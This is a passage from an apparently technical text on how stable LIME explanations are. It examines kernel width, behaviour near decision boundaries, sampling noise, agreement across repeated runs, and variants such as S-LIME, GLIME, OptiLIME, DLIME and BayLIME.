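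A wide neighbourhood can also make LIME miss a nearby bend in the boundary. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) plots the line along which LIME's surrogate equals 0.5 and compares it with the real boundary. For one instance, the nearest part of the real boundary slopes downwards but LIME's line slopes upwards. LIME's lines for instances scattered across the data also have similar slopes, although the real boundary differs near each instance. LIME had apparently fitted the overall shape of the boundary instead of the part next to each instance.

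Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in synthetic data, where they knew which features mattered. They used a decision tree to divide data with eight features into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the label. When LIME sampled with the full spread of the training data, its samples came from several regions, so it picked out the features that the tree used to separate them. When the researchers cut the standard deviation of the samples to a tenth of that, LIME found the three features that mattered within the region.

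A coefficient can even change sign if the neighbourhood extends past a peak. Dhurandhar and colleagues constructed a function that rises gently along $y$. Along $x$, it is flat, then rises abruptly, then falls gradually. They explained a point near the top of the abrupt rise, using samples with a variance of 0.5 and then of 2.0. The coefficient of $x$ changed from −0.033 to +0.084, while that of $y$ hardly changed, from 0.098 to 0.102. Pooling both sets of samples gave $x$ a coefficient of 0.029, which describes neither neighbourhood.

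That function bends sharply at this point but has no decision boundary there. Similar bends also occur well inside a class, for example where a forest's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and falls again. A user who checks only whether the prediction is close to 0.5 would miss them.

### A change of predicted class

In the one-feature example, crossing the boundary has almost no effect on the surrogate's slope. With a width of 0.2, the slope is −1.99 both at 0.999, just inside the band, and at 1.001, just outside it. This is because the surrogate approximates the probability of class 1 at both points, and the two neighbourhoods are almost identical.

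The chart can still look completely different if it explains the predicted class. The model predicts class 1 at 0.999 and class 0 at 1.001, so the slopes on the two charts are −1.99 and +1.99. With two classes, every coefficient changes sign when the predicted class changes. An applicant whose probability of approval is 0.501 might see income as the main reason for approval, while an applicant at 0.499 might see the same income as the main reason against refusal.

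The reversal in the weights' signs is only a problem of presentation. The LIME package explains class 1 by default, whichever class the model predicts, but the setting `top_labels=1` makes it explain the predicted class, which changes at the boundary. Anyone comparing explanations on both sides of a boundary should use the same class for both, or a stability measure will count the reversal as a large change.

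When a classifier has three or more classes and a review moves from "neutral" to "positive", the new chart explains a different probability, and its coefficients need not be the old ones with their signs reversed. A word's coefficients across all the classes add up to about zero, as long as each explanation uses the same words.

Some evidence suggests that label changes account for little of the instability in text classifiers. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how often explanations changed when the input text did, in 64,800 cases across six models, then repeated the analysis on only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. For BERT, the instability score fell only from 0.475 to 0.471. For Llama 70B, a much larger model, it fell from 0.083 to 0.075. The boundary could still have an effect, because a prediction can move towards it,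 say from 0.95 to 0.55, or start near it, without changing its label.

### Noise from random sampling

The slopes so far assume unlimited samples. With 5,000 samples, each run also has a random error, whose size depends on how badly the surrogate fits. Garreau and von Luxburg write the surrogate's coefficients, without the ridge penalty, as the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Let $z_i$ be the features of sample $i$, with a leading 1 for the intercept, let $\pi_i$ be its weight, and let $\beta$ be the coefficients that LIME would find with unlimited samples. The error that this ideal surrogate makes on the sample is $e_i = f_i - z_i^{\top}\beta$, where $f_i$ is the output of the black box. The coefficients from an actual run, $\hat\beta$, then satisfy

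$$\hat\beta - \beta = \Bigl(\sum_i \pi_i z_i z_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_i \pi_i z_i e_i$$

If the surrogate fits perfectly, every $e_i$ is zero and every run gives the same coefficients, provided that there are enough samples to determine them. Otherwise, the errors do not cancel exactly in a finite sample, and what remains differs from run to run. For a large number of samples $n$, the variance is approximately

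$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,M^{-1} V M^{-1}, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi z z^{\top}\bigr], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^2 e^2 z z^{\top}\bigr]$$

$M$ measures how much weighted variation the features have, and $V$ measures how large the surrogate's errors are and where they occur. Statisticians call this a sandwich formula, with $M^{-1}$ as the bread and $V$ as the meat. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the weights appear to the first power in $M$ and squared in $V$. If all the errors double, the variance quadruples, and LIME needs four times as many samples to reach the same precision.

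Buja and colleagues stress that this variation arises even if the response contains no randomness. This is usually the case with LIME, because a black box normally returns the same probability for the same input. The variation comes from fitting a straight line to different random points on a curve.

The errors are large if the neighbourhood straddles a jump, because a straight line cannot fit a jump. For the one-feature example, the formula reduces to $\mathbb{E}[(a-c)^2e^2]/(nh^4)$. The table gives the resulting standard deviation of the slope for 5,000 samples, with its size relative to the slope in brackets.

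| Width $h$ | Instance at 0.9 | Instance at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.022 (1%) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0077 (2%) | 0.0044 (8%) |
| 2 | 0.0031 (4%) | 0.0029 (3%) |

In absolute terms, the instance near the boundary has the noisier slope at every width, though only slightly at a width of 2. But the noise is small compared with the effect of changing the width. Increasing the width from 1 to 2 changes the slope at 0.9 by 0.26, more than thirty times the standard deviation at a width of 1. Someone who ran LIME twice with the same settings would see two nearly identical slopes and could wrongly conclude that the explanation was reliable.

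Formulas that assume the same error variance everywhere can overestimate or underestimate this noise. Visani and colleagues' formula for weighted ridge regression uses a single error variance for all samples. In the example, that assumption gives a standard deviation of 0.0020 for the instance at 3 with a width of 1, less than half the correct 0.0044. Few samples reach the band from there, but those that do are far from the centre and have large errors, so they strongly affect the slope. In a regression on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, Buja and colleagues found that the sandwich standard errors for the individual variables were between 0.58 and 1.84 times the usual ones.

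The surrogate's error can be larger away from the boundary than at it. The S-shaped curve of a logistic regression is steepest at a probability of 0.5, but it is also almost straight there. It bends most at about 0.21 and 0.79. In a narrow neighbourhood, a straight line can therefore fit better at 0.50 than at 0.79, even though 0.79 is farther from the boundary.

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) tested LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on models that predict the outcome of business processes. In many cases, the faithfulness of an explanation showed no trend with the predicted probability. Hill and colleagues mapped the uncertainty estimates that BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, produces for its coefficients. The estimates were fairly uniform across the inputs and did not rise where the boundary was complex,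 even on synthetic data with a boundary that oscillates rapidly near the centre.

Hill and colleagues see the uniform map as a shortcoming of BayesLIME, which they think measures only how well it has estimated its coefficients. The map also counts against the simple idea that random noise must peak at a complicated boundary. Their own uncertainty measure does rise there, but this is weak evidence, because the measure is built on the assumption that explanations have less in common when the boundary between them is complex.

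### Flat regions

Far from a boundary, the coefficients are often small, which limits their absolute changes, though their relative changes may be larger. Suppose a black box's probability follows the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth S-shaped curve, with its decision boundary at 0. The fitted slope is then the density at $c$ of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1 + h^2$.

| Width $h$ | Slope at the boundary | Slope at 3 |
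|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.391 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.073 |

The slope at the boundary falls by 0.21, or about half, between the narrowest and the widest neighbourhood. The slope at 3, where the probability is 0.999, rises by only 0.07 but becomes 14 times as large. The explanation at the boundary is therefore less stable in absolute terms but more stable in relative terms.

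Small coefficients also make a ranking unstable. Suppose two columns have true coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20 for a borderline applicant, and sampling gives each an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first column will almost always rank above the second. For a safe applicant, suppose the coefficients are 0.003 and 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.001. Although the error is ten times smaller, the columns will be in the wrong order in about 24% of runs.

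*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found signs of this effect by running SHAP repeatedly on confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The explanations of uncertain predictions generally differed more between runs, as the boundary argument suggests. But the feature rankings for some confident predictions differed about as much as random rankings, or more. On one data set, GMSC, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several types of model. The paper attributes this to small gaps between neighbouring features in the ranking, which let modest fluctuations reverse their order.

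SHAP chooses and weights its samples differently from LIME, so the SHAP figures do not apply to LIME. The same mechanism could still affect LIME, because it requires only small coefficients and some random error, both of which can occur in LIME.

Very narrow kernels can also produce flat explanations, but for a different reason. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, ran LIME without bins on the wine data, and all the coefficients were zero at a width setting of 0.1. The ridge penalty can cause this. With four columns, 5,000 samples centred on the instance and a kernel width of 0.1 standard deviations, all the samples except the original have a combined weight of only about 0.5, and the default penalty shrinks each coefficient to about 0.5% of its unpenalised value. A zero coefficient in this case means that LIME had too little data nearby, so it isn't evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

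A flat region also makes it harder to say what would change the decision. If a safe applicant's neighbourhood lies wholly on one side of the boundary, the samples include no refusals for the local model to learn from. *ABLE* illustrates this with a local model that classifies every neighbouring point correctly even though its own boundary runs in the wrong direction. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) concludes that a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the decision to change, requires a neighbourhood that extends to the nearest points of the boundary.

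How serious this is depends on the black box. LIME fits probabilities rather than labels, so for a logistic regression it can find the right direction even from a change of 0.998 to 0.999. A decision tree may return exactly the same probability throughout the region, in which case the samples contain no information about where the boundary is.

### Deleting words can take a confident review to the boundary

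Even when a text classifier is confident about a review, its output can vary widely across LIME's copies of that review, because the copies may be missing most of the words. Suppose a review has eight distinct words, each of which adds 1 to the classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and the full review has log-odds of 5, a probability of 0.993. A copy with five words missing has log-odds of 0, so it lies on the decision boundary. At the default kernel width, LIME still gives that copy a weight of 0.30.

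By symmetry, all eight words get the same coefficient, about 0.12 with unlimited samples. Deleting one word from the full review lowers the probability by only 0.011. LIME's coefficient is about eleven times as large because it mostly reflects copies in which the probability has begun to fall.

Now suppose the full review has log-odds of 0, which puts it on the boundary. Deleting one word lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.27, a drop of 0.23, but LIME's coefficient for each word is only about 0.06. Most copies have lost several words, and their probabilities are already so close to zero that losing another word makes little difference. Each word's coefficient is therefore half as large in the borderline review as in the confident one, although deleting the word has about twenty times the effect.

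The ranking is unaffected in this example because all the words are equal. In real reviews, the words differ and interact, and their ranking may also depend on whether the copies fall on the steep or flat part of the curve. The predicted probability of the original text is therefore a poor guide to whether LIME's samples cross a boundary. The probabilities of the copies with substantial weight, which LIME has already computed, are a better guide.

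### Size or ranking?

The size of a coefficient matters when someone uses it to predict the effect of an edit. If an analyst reads that a word contributes 0.12 and expects removing it to lower the probability by that much, an error of 0.1 makes the explanation useless for this purpose, even if the word correctly ranks first. Size also matters when comparing instances, for example to see whether a model relies more on age for one applicant than for another. The one-feature example suggests that a steep boundary is the greater problem for both uses, because the coefficients there are large and depend heavily on the width.

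Ranking matters if the user sees only the top few features. A lender that gives refused applicants their three main reasons needs the right three in the right order, but small errors in the coefficients are harmless if the gaps between coefficients are larger. The ranking can be wrong for a borderline applicant near a bend, as for Ann and Ben, or for a clearly refused applicant whose coefficients are all close to zero. When all the coefficients are that small, a chart that scales its longest bar to the full width will make a coefficient of 0.003 look decisive. Printing the coefficients next to the bars, with their spread over several runs, lets the user see that the order may be noise.

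## Do repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation?

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" in 2016. Other researchers have since run it up to 100 times on the same input and found that the top few features usually stay the same across random seeds, though their order can change, and that lower-ranked features often differ. The amount of variation depends heavily on the classifier and the data.

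### One tumour, a hundred explanations

In *S-LIME* (a different method from Gaudel et al.'s *s-LIME*), Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, using a standard breast cancer data set with 569 rows and 30 features. The forest reached about 95% accuracy on held-out rows. They then explained its prediction for one test row 100 times, each time using 1,000 perturbed samples and the Lasso to choose five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The features in the remaining two places varied between runs, and even the leading three changed order.

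Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Over 20 runs on one row, the average index was 0.61 for the top feature, 1.0 for the top two and the top three, 0.66 for the top four and 0.59 for the top five. The same two features always took the first two places, but their order varied. The average of 0.61 for the top feature means one of them came first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

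Part of this variation comes from the Lasso. Zhou and colleagues show this with the black box $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with independent features. A linear surrogate can fit it perfectly, so an ordinary regression would return the same three coefficients in every run. But the Lasso adds features one at a time, according to how strongly each correlates with what the surrogate has not yet explained. With 1,000 samples, those correlations are noisy enough that $x_3$ entered before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. A chart limited to two features would show $x_3$ instead of $x_2$ in those runs.

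The breast cancer result probably overstates how much default runs vary, since they use 5,000 samples. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the noise at that setting would be a little less than half as large. The result also covers only one row. Across 50 test rows, the average index was higher, at 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five.

A harder case was a neural network that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which LIME treated as 600 separate features. Across 50 patients, the average index was 0.54 for the top feature and 0.34 for the top five. Two lists of five that share three features have an index of 0.43, so the top-five lists shared fewer than three features on average.

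Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and explained two high-risk records 50 times each. The explanations for both records consistently contained the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. This result covers only two records and doesn't show whether the order or coefficients of the features also stayed the same.

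Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on a simple word-counting classifier that separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs. For another, only one of the selected words, "information", had any plausible connection to the topic. They count this difference between posts as a third source of uncertainty, besides random sampling and the choice of settings. Unlike the other two, it may come from the classifier rather than from LIME. If the classifier relied on uninformative words, a better explainer would list them too.

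### Measuring the agreement

Visani and colleagues propose two indices for comparing repeated runs, both between 0 and 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently the runs select the same features. It divides the number of features each pair of runs shares by the number of features in each explanation, then averages the results over all pairs.

Suppose LIME explains a loan decision three times, using three features each time. The first and third runs select income, debt and age, and the second selects income, debt and savings. The first and third runs share all three features, and each of the other two pairs shares two. The VSI is therefore $(1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.78$, or 78 on the scale.

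The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature gets the same coefficient in every run. It puts a confidence interval around each coefficient and treats two coefficients as equal if their intervals overlap. In the table, each interval extends 0.02 on either side of the coefficient.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Pairs that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 3 of 3 |
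| Debt | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2 of 3 |

The CSI for these two features is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 83.

Neither index is easy to interpret without knowing the settings. The VSI ignores the order of the features, so the top two could keep swapping places without lowering it. It also rises automatically when the chart shows most of the columns. Two lists of 10 features from a table of 12 must share at least 8, so the VSI cannot fall below 80. The CSI can be higher when the estimates are less precise, because wide intervals overlap more easily. If the intervals in the example extended 0.03 either side, all the pairs would overlap and the CSI would be 100. The interval calculation also assumes a single error variance for all samples, which can make the intervals too narrow or too wide.

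### Why a narrow kernel makes runs differ

The 2016 argument for robustness relies on the low weight of distant samples, but that low weight also leaves fewer samples to estimate the coefficients from. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \pi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average, if the errors are equally large everywhere. For example, the weights 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 sum to 1.8 and their squares sum to 1.28, so the effective sample size is $1.8^2/1.28 \approx 2.5$. Five equal weights would give 5, and a single dominant weight would give a value close to 1.

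The middle column gives the formula's values for 5,000 samples of a review with 20 distinct words. A word's coefficient depends on comparing copies with and without the word, so the last column gives the effective number of copies that lack that word.

| Kernel width | Effective sample size | Without a given word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 3,190 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 1,490 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 740 | 90 |

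At a kernel width of 0.05, copies missing only a few words get nearly all the weight, so the copies missing any given word get very little. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, using a small decision tree as the black box. The coefficients varied visibly more across runs at a width of 0.05 than at the default, although their order stayed the same.

A narrower kernel leaves fewer samples with much weight, but this does not always increase the noise, because the surrogate's errors also shrink if the black box is nearly linear close to the instance. Near a jump in the black box's output, the errors do not shrink enough to offset the loss of samples.

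The loss can be far more severe for images. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measures distance by the square root of the number of hidden patches. At a width of 0.25, an image with one hidden patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with 10 of its 20 patches hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The original image has a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is about 1 however many samples LIME draws. These figures do not apply to text, where LIME uses the cosine distance and often deletes just a few words.

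In a ten-column table with the default bins, the sample weights hardly differ, so the effective sample size is about 98% of the actual one. If two default runs give different explanations for such a table, the cause is the surrogate's poor fit, not a shortage of samples with enough weight.

### How many samples are enough?

Mardaoui and Garreau proved how many samples are sufficient for text. Let $d$ be the number of distinct words, $\nu$ the kernel width, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable distance between the estimated coefficients and their limits, and $\eta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a black box that outputs a probability, it is enough to have

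$$n \ge 2^9 \cdot 70^4 \; d^{\,9}\, e^{10/\nu^2}\; \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With 20 distinct words, the default width and a 5% chance that the error exceeds 0.1, this comes to more than $10^{94}$ samples. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the requirement by at least 512.

These numbers are far too large to guide anyone's choice. A review with 20 distinct words has only 1,048,575 shortened copies, so querying each copy once and weighting the outputs correctly would give the limiting coefficients exactly. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the bound grows too fast with $d$. Using a linear black box, they saw no difference in how closely the runs matched the theory between a review with 29 distinct words and one with 52.

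Their formulas suggest that, for a long text and a very wide kernel, the variance of each coefficient is about $6s^2/n$ if the surrogate's errors have a typical size $s$ everywhere. This estimate does not depend on the length of the text. With errors of 0.1 and 5,000 samples, each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.0035.

Long texts are still a problem because their coefficients tend to be smaller. If the coefficients add up to 1, they average 0.05 in a review with 20 distinct words but 0.005 in one with 200. Two words with true coefficients of 0.006 and 0.005 would appear in the wrong order in about 42% of runs. So the top ten words of a long review may change with the seed even if LIME estimates each coefficient as precisely as in a short one.

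LIME's coefficients can also differ little when a table has many columns. When Visani and colleagues explained a credit model with 100 columns, many coefficients were low and almost all the features seemed equally important. They attribute this to the kernel, because distances become harder to tell apart as the number of columns grows, and they recommend reducing the number of columns before training the model.

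### Adding samples until the order settles

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, and S-LIME estimates how many a particular explanation needs. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two best candidates. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be their correlations with the part of the output that the model has not yet explained, and let $\hat v$ be the estimated variance of a single sample's contribution to the difference. S-LIME accepts the leading candidate if

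$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk that a new run would reverse the order. The factor of 2 is there because the new run would have its own sampling noise as well. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates the sample size at which a gap of that size would pass, draws the extra samples and starts again.

Suppose that with 1,000 samples the gap is 0.8 times the square root in the formula. A new run would then reverse the order about 21% of the time. S-LIME would increase the sample size to $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.8)^2$, or about 4,200. Two equally important features would never pass the test, so the user has to set a maximum sample size. The table shows the average Jaccard index for plain LIME, which always uses 1,000 samples, and for S-LIME.

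| Black box and data | Top feature | Top five | Maximum samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer, 50 rows | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 10,000 |
| Neural network, breast cancer, 1 row | 0.73 → 1.0 | 0.55 → 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer, 1 row | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 100,000 |
| Neural network, sepsis, 50 rows | 0.54 → 1.0 | 0.34 → 0.99 | 100,000 |

The improvement is large for three of the four, and the sepsis result is especially impressive. However, Zhou and colleagues do not compare S-LIME with plain LIME at the same number of samples, so the table mostly measures the benefit of a bigger sample. The test itself contributes by stopping the sampling early when the order is already clear. At ten milliseconds per query, 100,000 samples take about 17 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for 1,000.

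For the forest, agreement between runs on the top five features improved little. In the row that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, two features had nearly equal effects, and either could rank fifth. Always listing the same one would falsely suggest to the user that it matters more. A chart could show the two as tied.

### Drawing samples that all count

GLIME wastes fewer queries than LIME, which samples widely and then gives most samples a tiny weight. GLIME builds the weight into the sampling probability, so all samples count equally in the regression. With unlimited samples, and with the ridge penalty rescaled to match, this version of GLIME gives the same coefficients as LIME.

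For text, this would mean drawing mostly copies with only a few words removed. In the review with 20 distinct words, all 5,000 GLIME samples would carry full weight, whereas LIME's effective sample size at a width of 0.05 is 740. GLIME would therefore need about a seventh as many queries as LIME for the same precision. At the default width, LIME's effective sample size is already 3,190, so GLIME would need only about a third fewer queries.

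Tan and colleagues tested the method with ten seeds on each of 100 photographs. At a width of 0.25, LIME's average Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the weights made LIME much more stable at narrow widths, which supports their view that tiny weights were the main cause of the instability. GLIME's index was 0.95 with 128 samples and 0.998 with 1,024.

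The last figure, near-perfect agreement, may mean only that no run learned anything about the patches. In the paper's formula, GLIME hides each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\sigma^2})$, which is about one in nine million at a width of 0.25. If the experiment followed this formula, all 1,024 samples of an image with 20 patches would almost certainly be the untouched original.

At a width of 0.5, GLIME hides about 2% of the patches and the comparison is more meaningful. With 1,024 samples, GLIME's index was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ALIME, a variant of LIME that uses a neural network to calculate distances. At a width of 5, GLIME's index was 0.66 and ALIME's was 0.64. On 100 film reviews classified by DistilBERT, GLIME was also more stable than LIME at every width and sample size, and the improvement was largest at narrow widths.

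The claim that GLIME converges "exponentially faster" also needs some caution, because it is based on comparing the number of samples proven sufficient for each method to reach a given precision. As with the bound for text, LIME might need far fewer samples than the number proven sufficient.

### Widening the kernel

A wider kernel also increases the effective sample size, but it changes what LIME estimates. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (*OptiLIME*, 2020) studied this trade-off with a smooth curve fitted to 20 points of the function $x\sin(x) + 10$. As they widened the kernel, the CSI rose and the surrogate's $R^2$ fell. The wide kernel gave similar slopes in every run because each slope averaged over a long stretch of the curve, but a straight line fits such a long stretch poorly.

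OptiLIME lets the user set a target for $R^2$ and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. The search gives each width a score, which is $R^2$ if $R^2$ is at or below the target, and twice the target minus $R^2$ if it is above. With a target of 0.9, widths with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and 0.95 both score 0.85, and a width that exactly meets the target gets the best score, 0.9.

Visani and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 health measurements. The search tried 40 kernel widths for each of two people, taking 123 seconds for one and 147 for the other on a laptop. The second person needed a narrower kernel to reach an $R^2$ of 0.9, and both stability indices were low. OptiLIME therefore cannot guarantee a stable explanation, but it warns the user when the current sample size does not allow both a good fit and stability.

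Zhou and colleagues object that OptiLIME does not improve stability for a fixed kernel width. They are right, so the method is better suited to choosing a neighbourhood than to removing random noise. Accepting a lower $R^2$ to gain stability makes the explanation more global, and it may no longer describe the instance.

### Training rows and prior beliefs

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, removes LIME's random sampling. It groups the training rows into clusters, uses the instance's nearest neighbours to choose a cluster, and fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for that cluster's rows. With the same training data and settings, it gives the same explanation every time. Because these rows are real data, they also preserve the correlations between columns.

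DLIME needs access to the training data, however, and Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor in regions with few training rows. The breast cancer forest had about 455 training rows. Even a cluster with half of them would have fewer than eight rows for each of the 30 coefficients, and many of those rows might be far from the instance. The explanation is also still uncertain, because a different training sample could produce different clusters and therefore a different explanation. DLIME is hard to apply to text because other reviews contain different words, so they provide little evidence about the effect of deleting "superb" from this one.

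BayLIME, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the random samples but combines them with prior knowledge. (It is not the same method as BayesLIME.) The user states in advance what the coefficients are likely to be and how confident that belief is. For a single standardised feature, a Bayesian regression then returns a weighted average:

$$\beta = \frac{n_0\,\mu_0 + n\,\hat\beta}{n_0 + n}$$

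Here $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ equally weighted samples, $\mu_0$ is the coefficient the user expects, and $n_0$ is the number of samples that expectation counts as. Suppose 1,000 samples give a coefficient of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the user expected 0.30, with that expectation given the weight of another 1,000 samples. The combined estimate is 0.25, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

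Runs now differ half as much, whether or not the prior belief was right. If the true coefficient is 0.20, the prior has made the explanation more repeatable but less accurate. A good prior, for example one based on a reliable explanation of the same model, can improve both repeatability and accuracy. LIME's own ridge penalty works like a prior belief that every coefficient is zero, so a strong penalty also makes runs more similar.

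### What a fixed seed hides

Setting the random seed in the LIME package makes every run on the same input return the same chart. This helps in reproducing a published figure, but it does not make the estimate any less noisy. In the breast cancer example, one feature came first in 15 runs and another in 5. An analyst who fixes the seed will see only one of these two orders, and the chart will not show that a different seed could reverse it.

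A better use of seeds is to run LIME with 20 different ones and report each coefficient's average and spread. If every run uses the same features and the ridge penalty is light, averaging 20 runs of 5,000 samples each gives nearly the same precision as one run of 100,000. The separate runs also show which features are effectively tied in importance.

An explanation can be the same across all seeds and still be wrong. For example, a program that listed income, debt and age for every applicant would have a VSI of 100. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a point from each region of their synthetic data, and in several regions it mostly selected features that did not matter locally. Fixing the seed or drawing more samples from the same wide neighbourhood would not have corrected this.

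In the loan example with one column, almost every run would also show an income of 46,000 as counting in the applicant's favour, even though the model refused the loan because of that income. Comparing runs would not reveal this error because they agree, but the low $R^2$ is a warning sign.

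## Do small changes to the input change the explanation?

LIME's explanation can change considerably after a small edit to the input, even if the prediction stays the same. Part of this change is sampling noise, and part may reflect a real difference in how the classifier handles the two inputs.

### The worst nearby row

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure input stability by the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a small neighbourhood. Mathematicians call this a local Lipschitz constant. Let $e(x)$ be the list of coefficients that explains the instance $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the radius of the neighbourhood. The measure is then

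$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. Suppose two applicants are 0.05 apart on standardised columns, and their coefficients for income and debt are (0.30, −0.20) and (0.26, −0.17). The two lists of coefficients are also 0.05 apart, so this pair gives a ratio of 1. The first applicant's score is the highest such ratio over all neighbours. A score of 0 means that the explanation never changes, but no value is good enough for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only compare methods with one another.

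For tables, they trained random forests on standard public data sets and explained a random sample of test rows with LIME and SHAP. They searched for each row's worst neighbour within a radius of 0.1, allowing 40 calls to the explainer. The paper plots the scores without listing their values, so its conclusion is qualitative. It reports that most of the explanation methods they tested, on tables and images, are not robust to small changes. In one example from the Boston house-price data, two extremely close rows have considerably different explanations.

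Such a ratio is very sensitive to sampling noise. In the loan example with one column, two runs on the same applicant typically differ by about 0.02. If a run on a neighbour 0.01 away differs by that much, the ratio is 2, although the true explanations are identical. At a distance of 0.001, the ratio is 20. A search for the largest ratio will favour such pairs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention fixing the seed or averaging several runs, so their LIME scores may contain a lot of noise.

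Repeated runs make it possible to separate noise from the effect of the edit. Let $\hat e$ be the result of one run, $e$ the average over many runs, and $V$ the total sampling variance of the coefficients. For independent runs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat e(x)-\hat e(x')\|^2 = \|e(x)-e(x')\|^2 + V(x) + V(x')$$

Suppose two LIME runs on the same applicant typically differ by 0.05, and runs on two neighbouring applicants differ by 0.06. If the noise is the same for both applicants, the squared change due to the input is $0.0036 - 0.0025 = 0.0011$. The change due to the input is therefore about 0.033, a little over half the observed difference of 0.06.

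### Business data with 3% noise

An average over small random errors is closer to what most users will meet than a worst case. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score of this kind, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). They make 20 copies of a row and add random noise to every numerical value, with a standard deviation of 3% of that value. Categories stay the same. The score compares the explanation of the original row with those of the copies:

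$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|e_j(x)-e_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|e_j(x)|}\right)$$

The weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to the feature's rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. Suppose the original coefficients are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and those of a copy are 0.27, 0.22 and 0.13. The weighted change is 0.027 and the weighted size of the original explanation is 0.236, so this copy alone would give a score of 0.88, where 1 means that the noise did not change the explanation.

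The researchers used data on telephone customers who might cancel, German loan applicants and employees who might resign. Besides a random forest, they tested three gradient-boosted models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), which build trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. These are the average scores for LIME:

| Black box | Telco customers | German Credit | Employees |
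|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.669 |
| LightGBM | 0.810 | 0.636 | 0.524 |
| CatBoost | 0.800 | 0.713 | 0.652 |

The random forest has the highest score on all three data sets, though the scores on the Telco data are too close for the order to mean much. Văduva and colleagues describe LightGBM as the most fragile, but CatBoost scores slightly lower on the Telco data. Instability is concentrated in the less important features. When all features are weighted equally, LightGBM's score on the employee data drops from 0.524 to 0.050.

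On the same employee data, LightGBM scored 0.936 with SHAP. The black box and the kind of noise were the same, so most of the gap between 0.936 and 0.524 probably comes from the explainers. The SHAP version in this study calculates its values exactly, but LIME relies on random sampling, so it would score below 1 even if the copies were identical to the original. The study's lowest noise level is 1%, so it has no LIME score for unchanged rows to use as a baseline.

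Sampling noise may account for much of LIME's shortfall. The published algorithm adds noise to the input after scaling the numerical columns, so with standard scaling, a value one standard deviation from the mean moves by only about 0.03 standard deviations. If LIME used its default bins, the value in a normally distributed column would change bins in about 1% of the noisy copies. As long as no value changes bins, the explanation LIME would converge to with unlimited samples stays the same.

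### Replacing a few words

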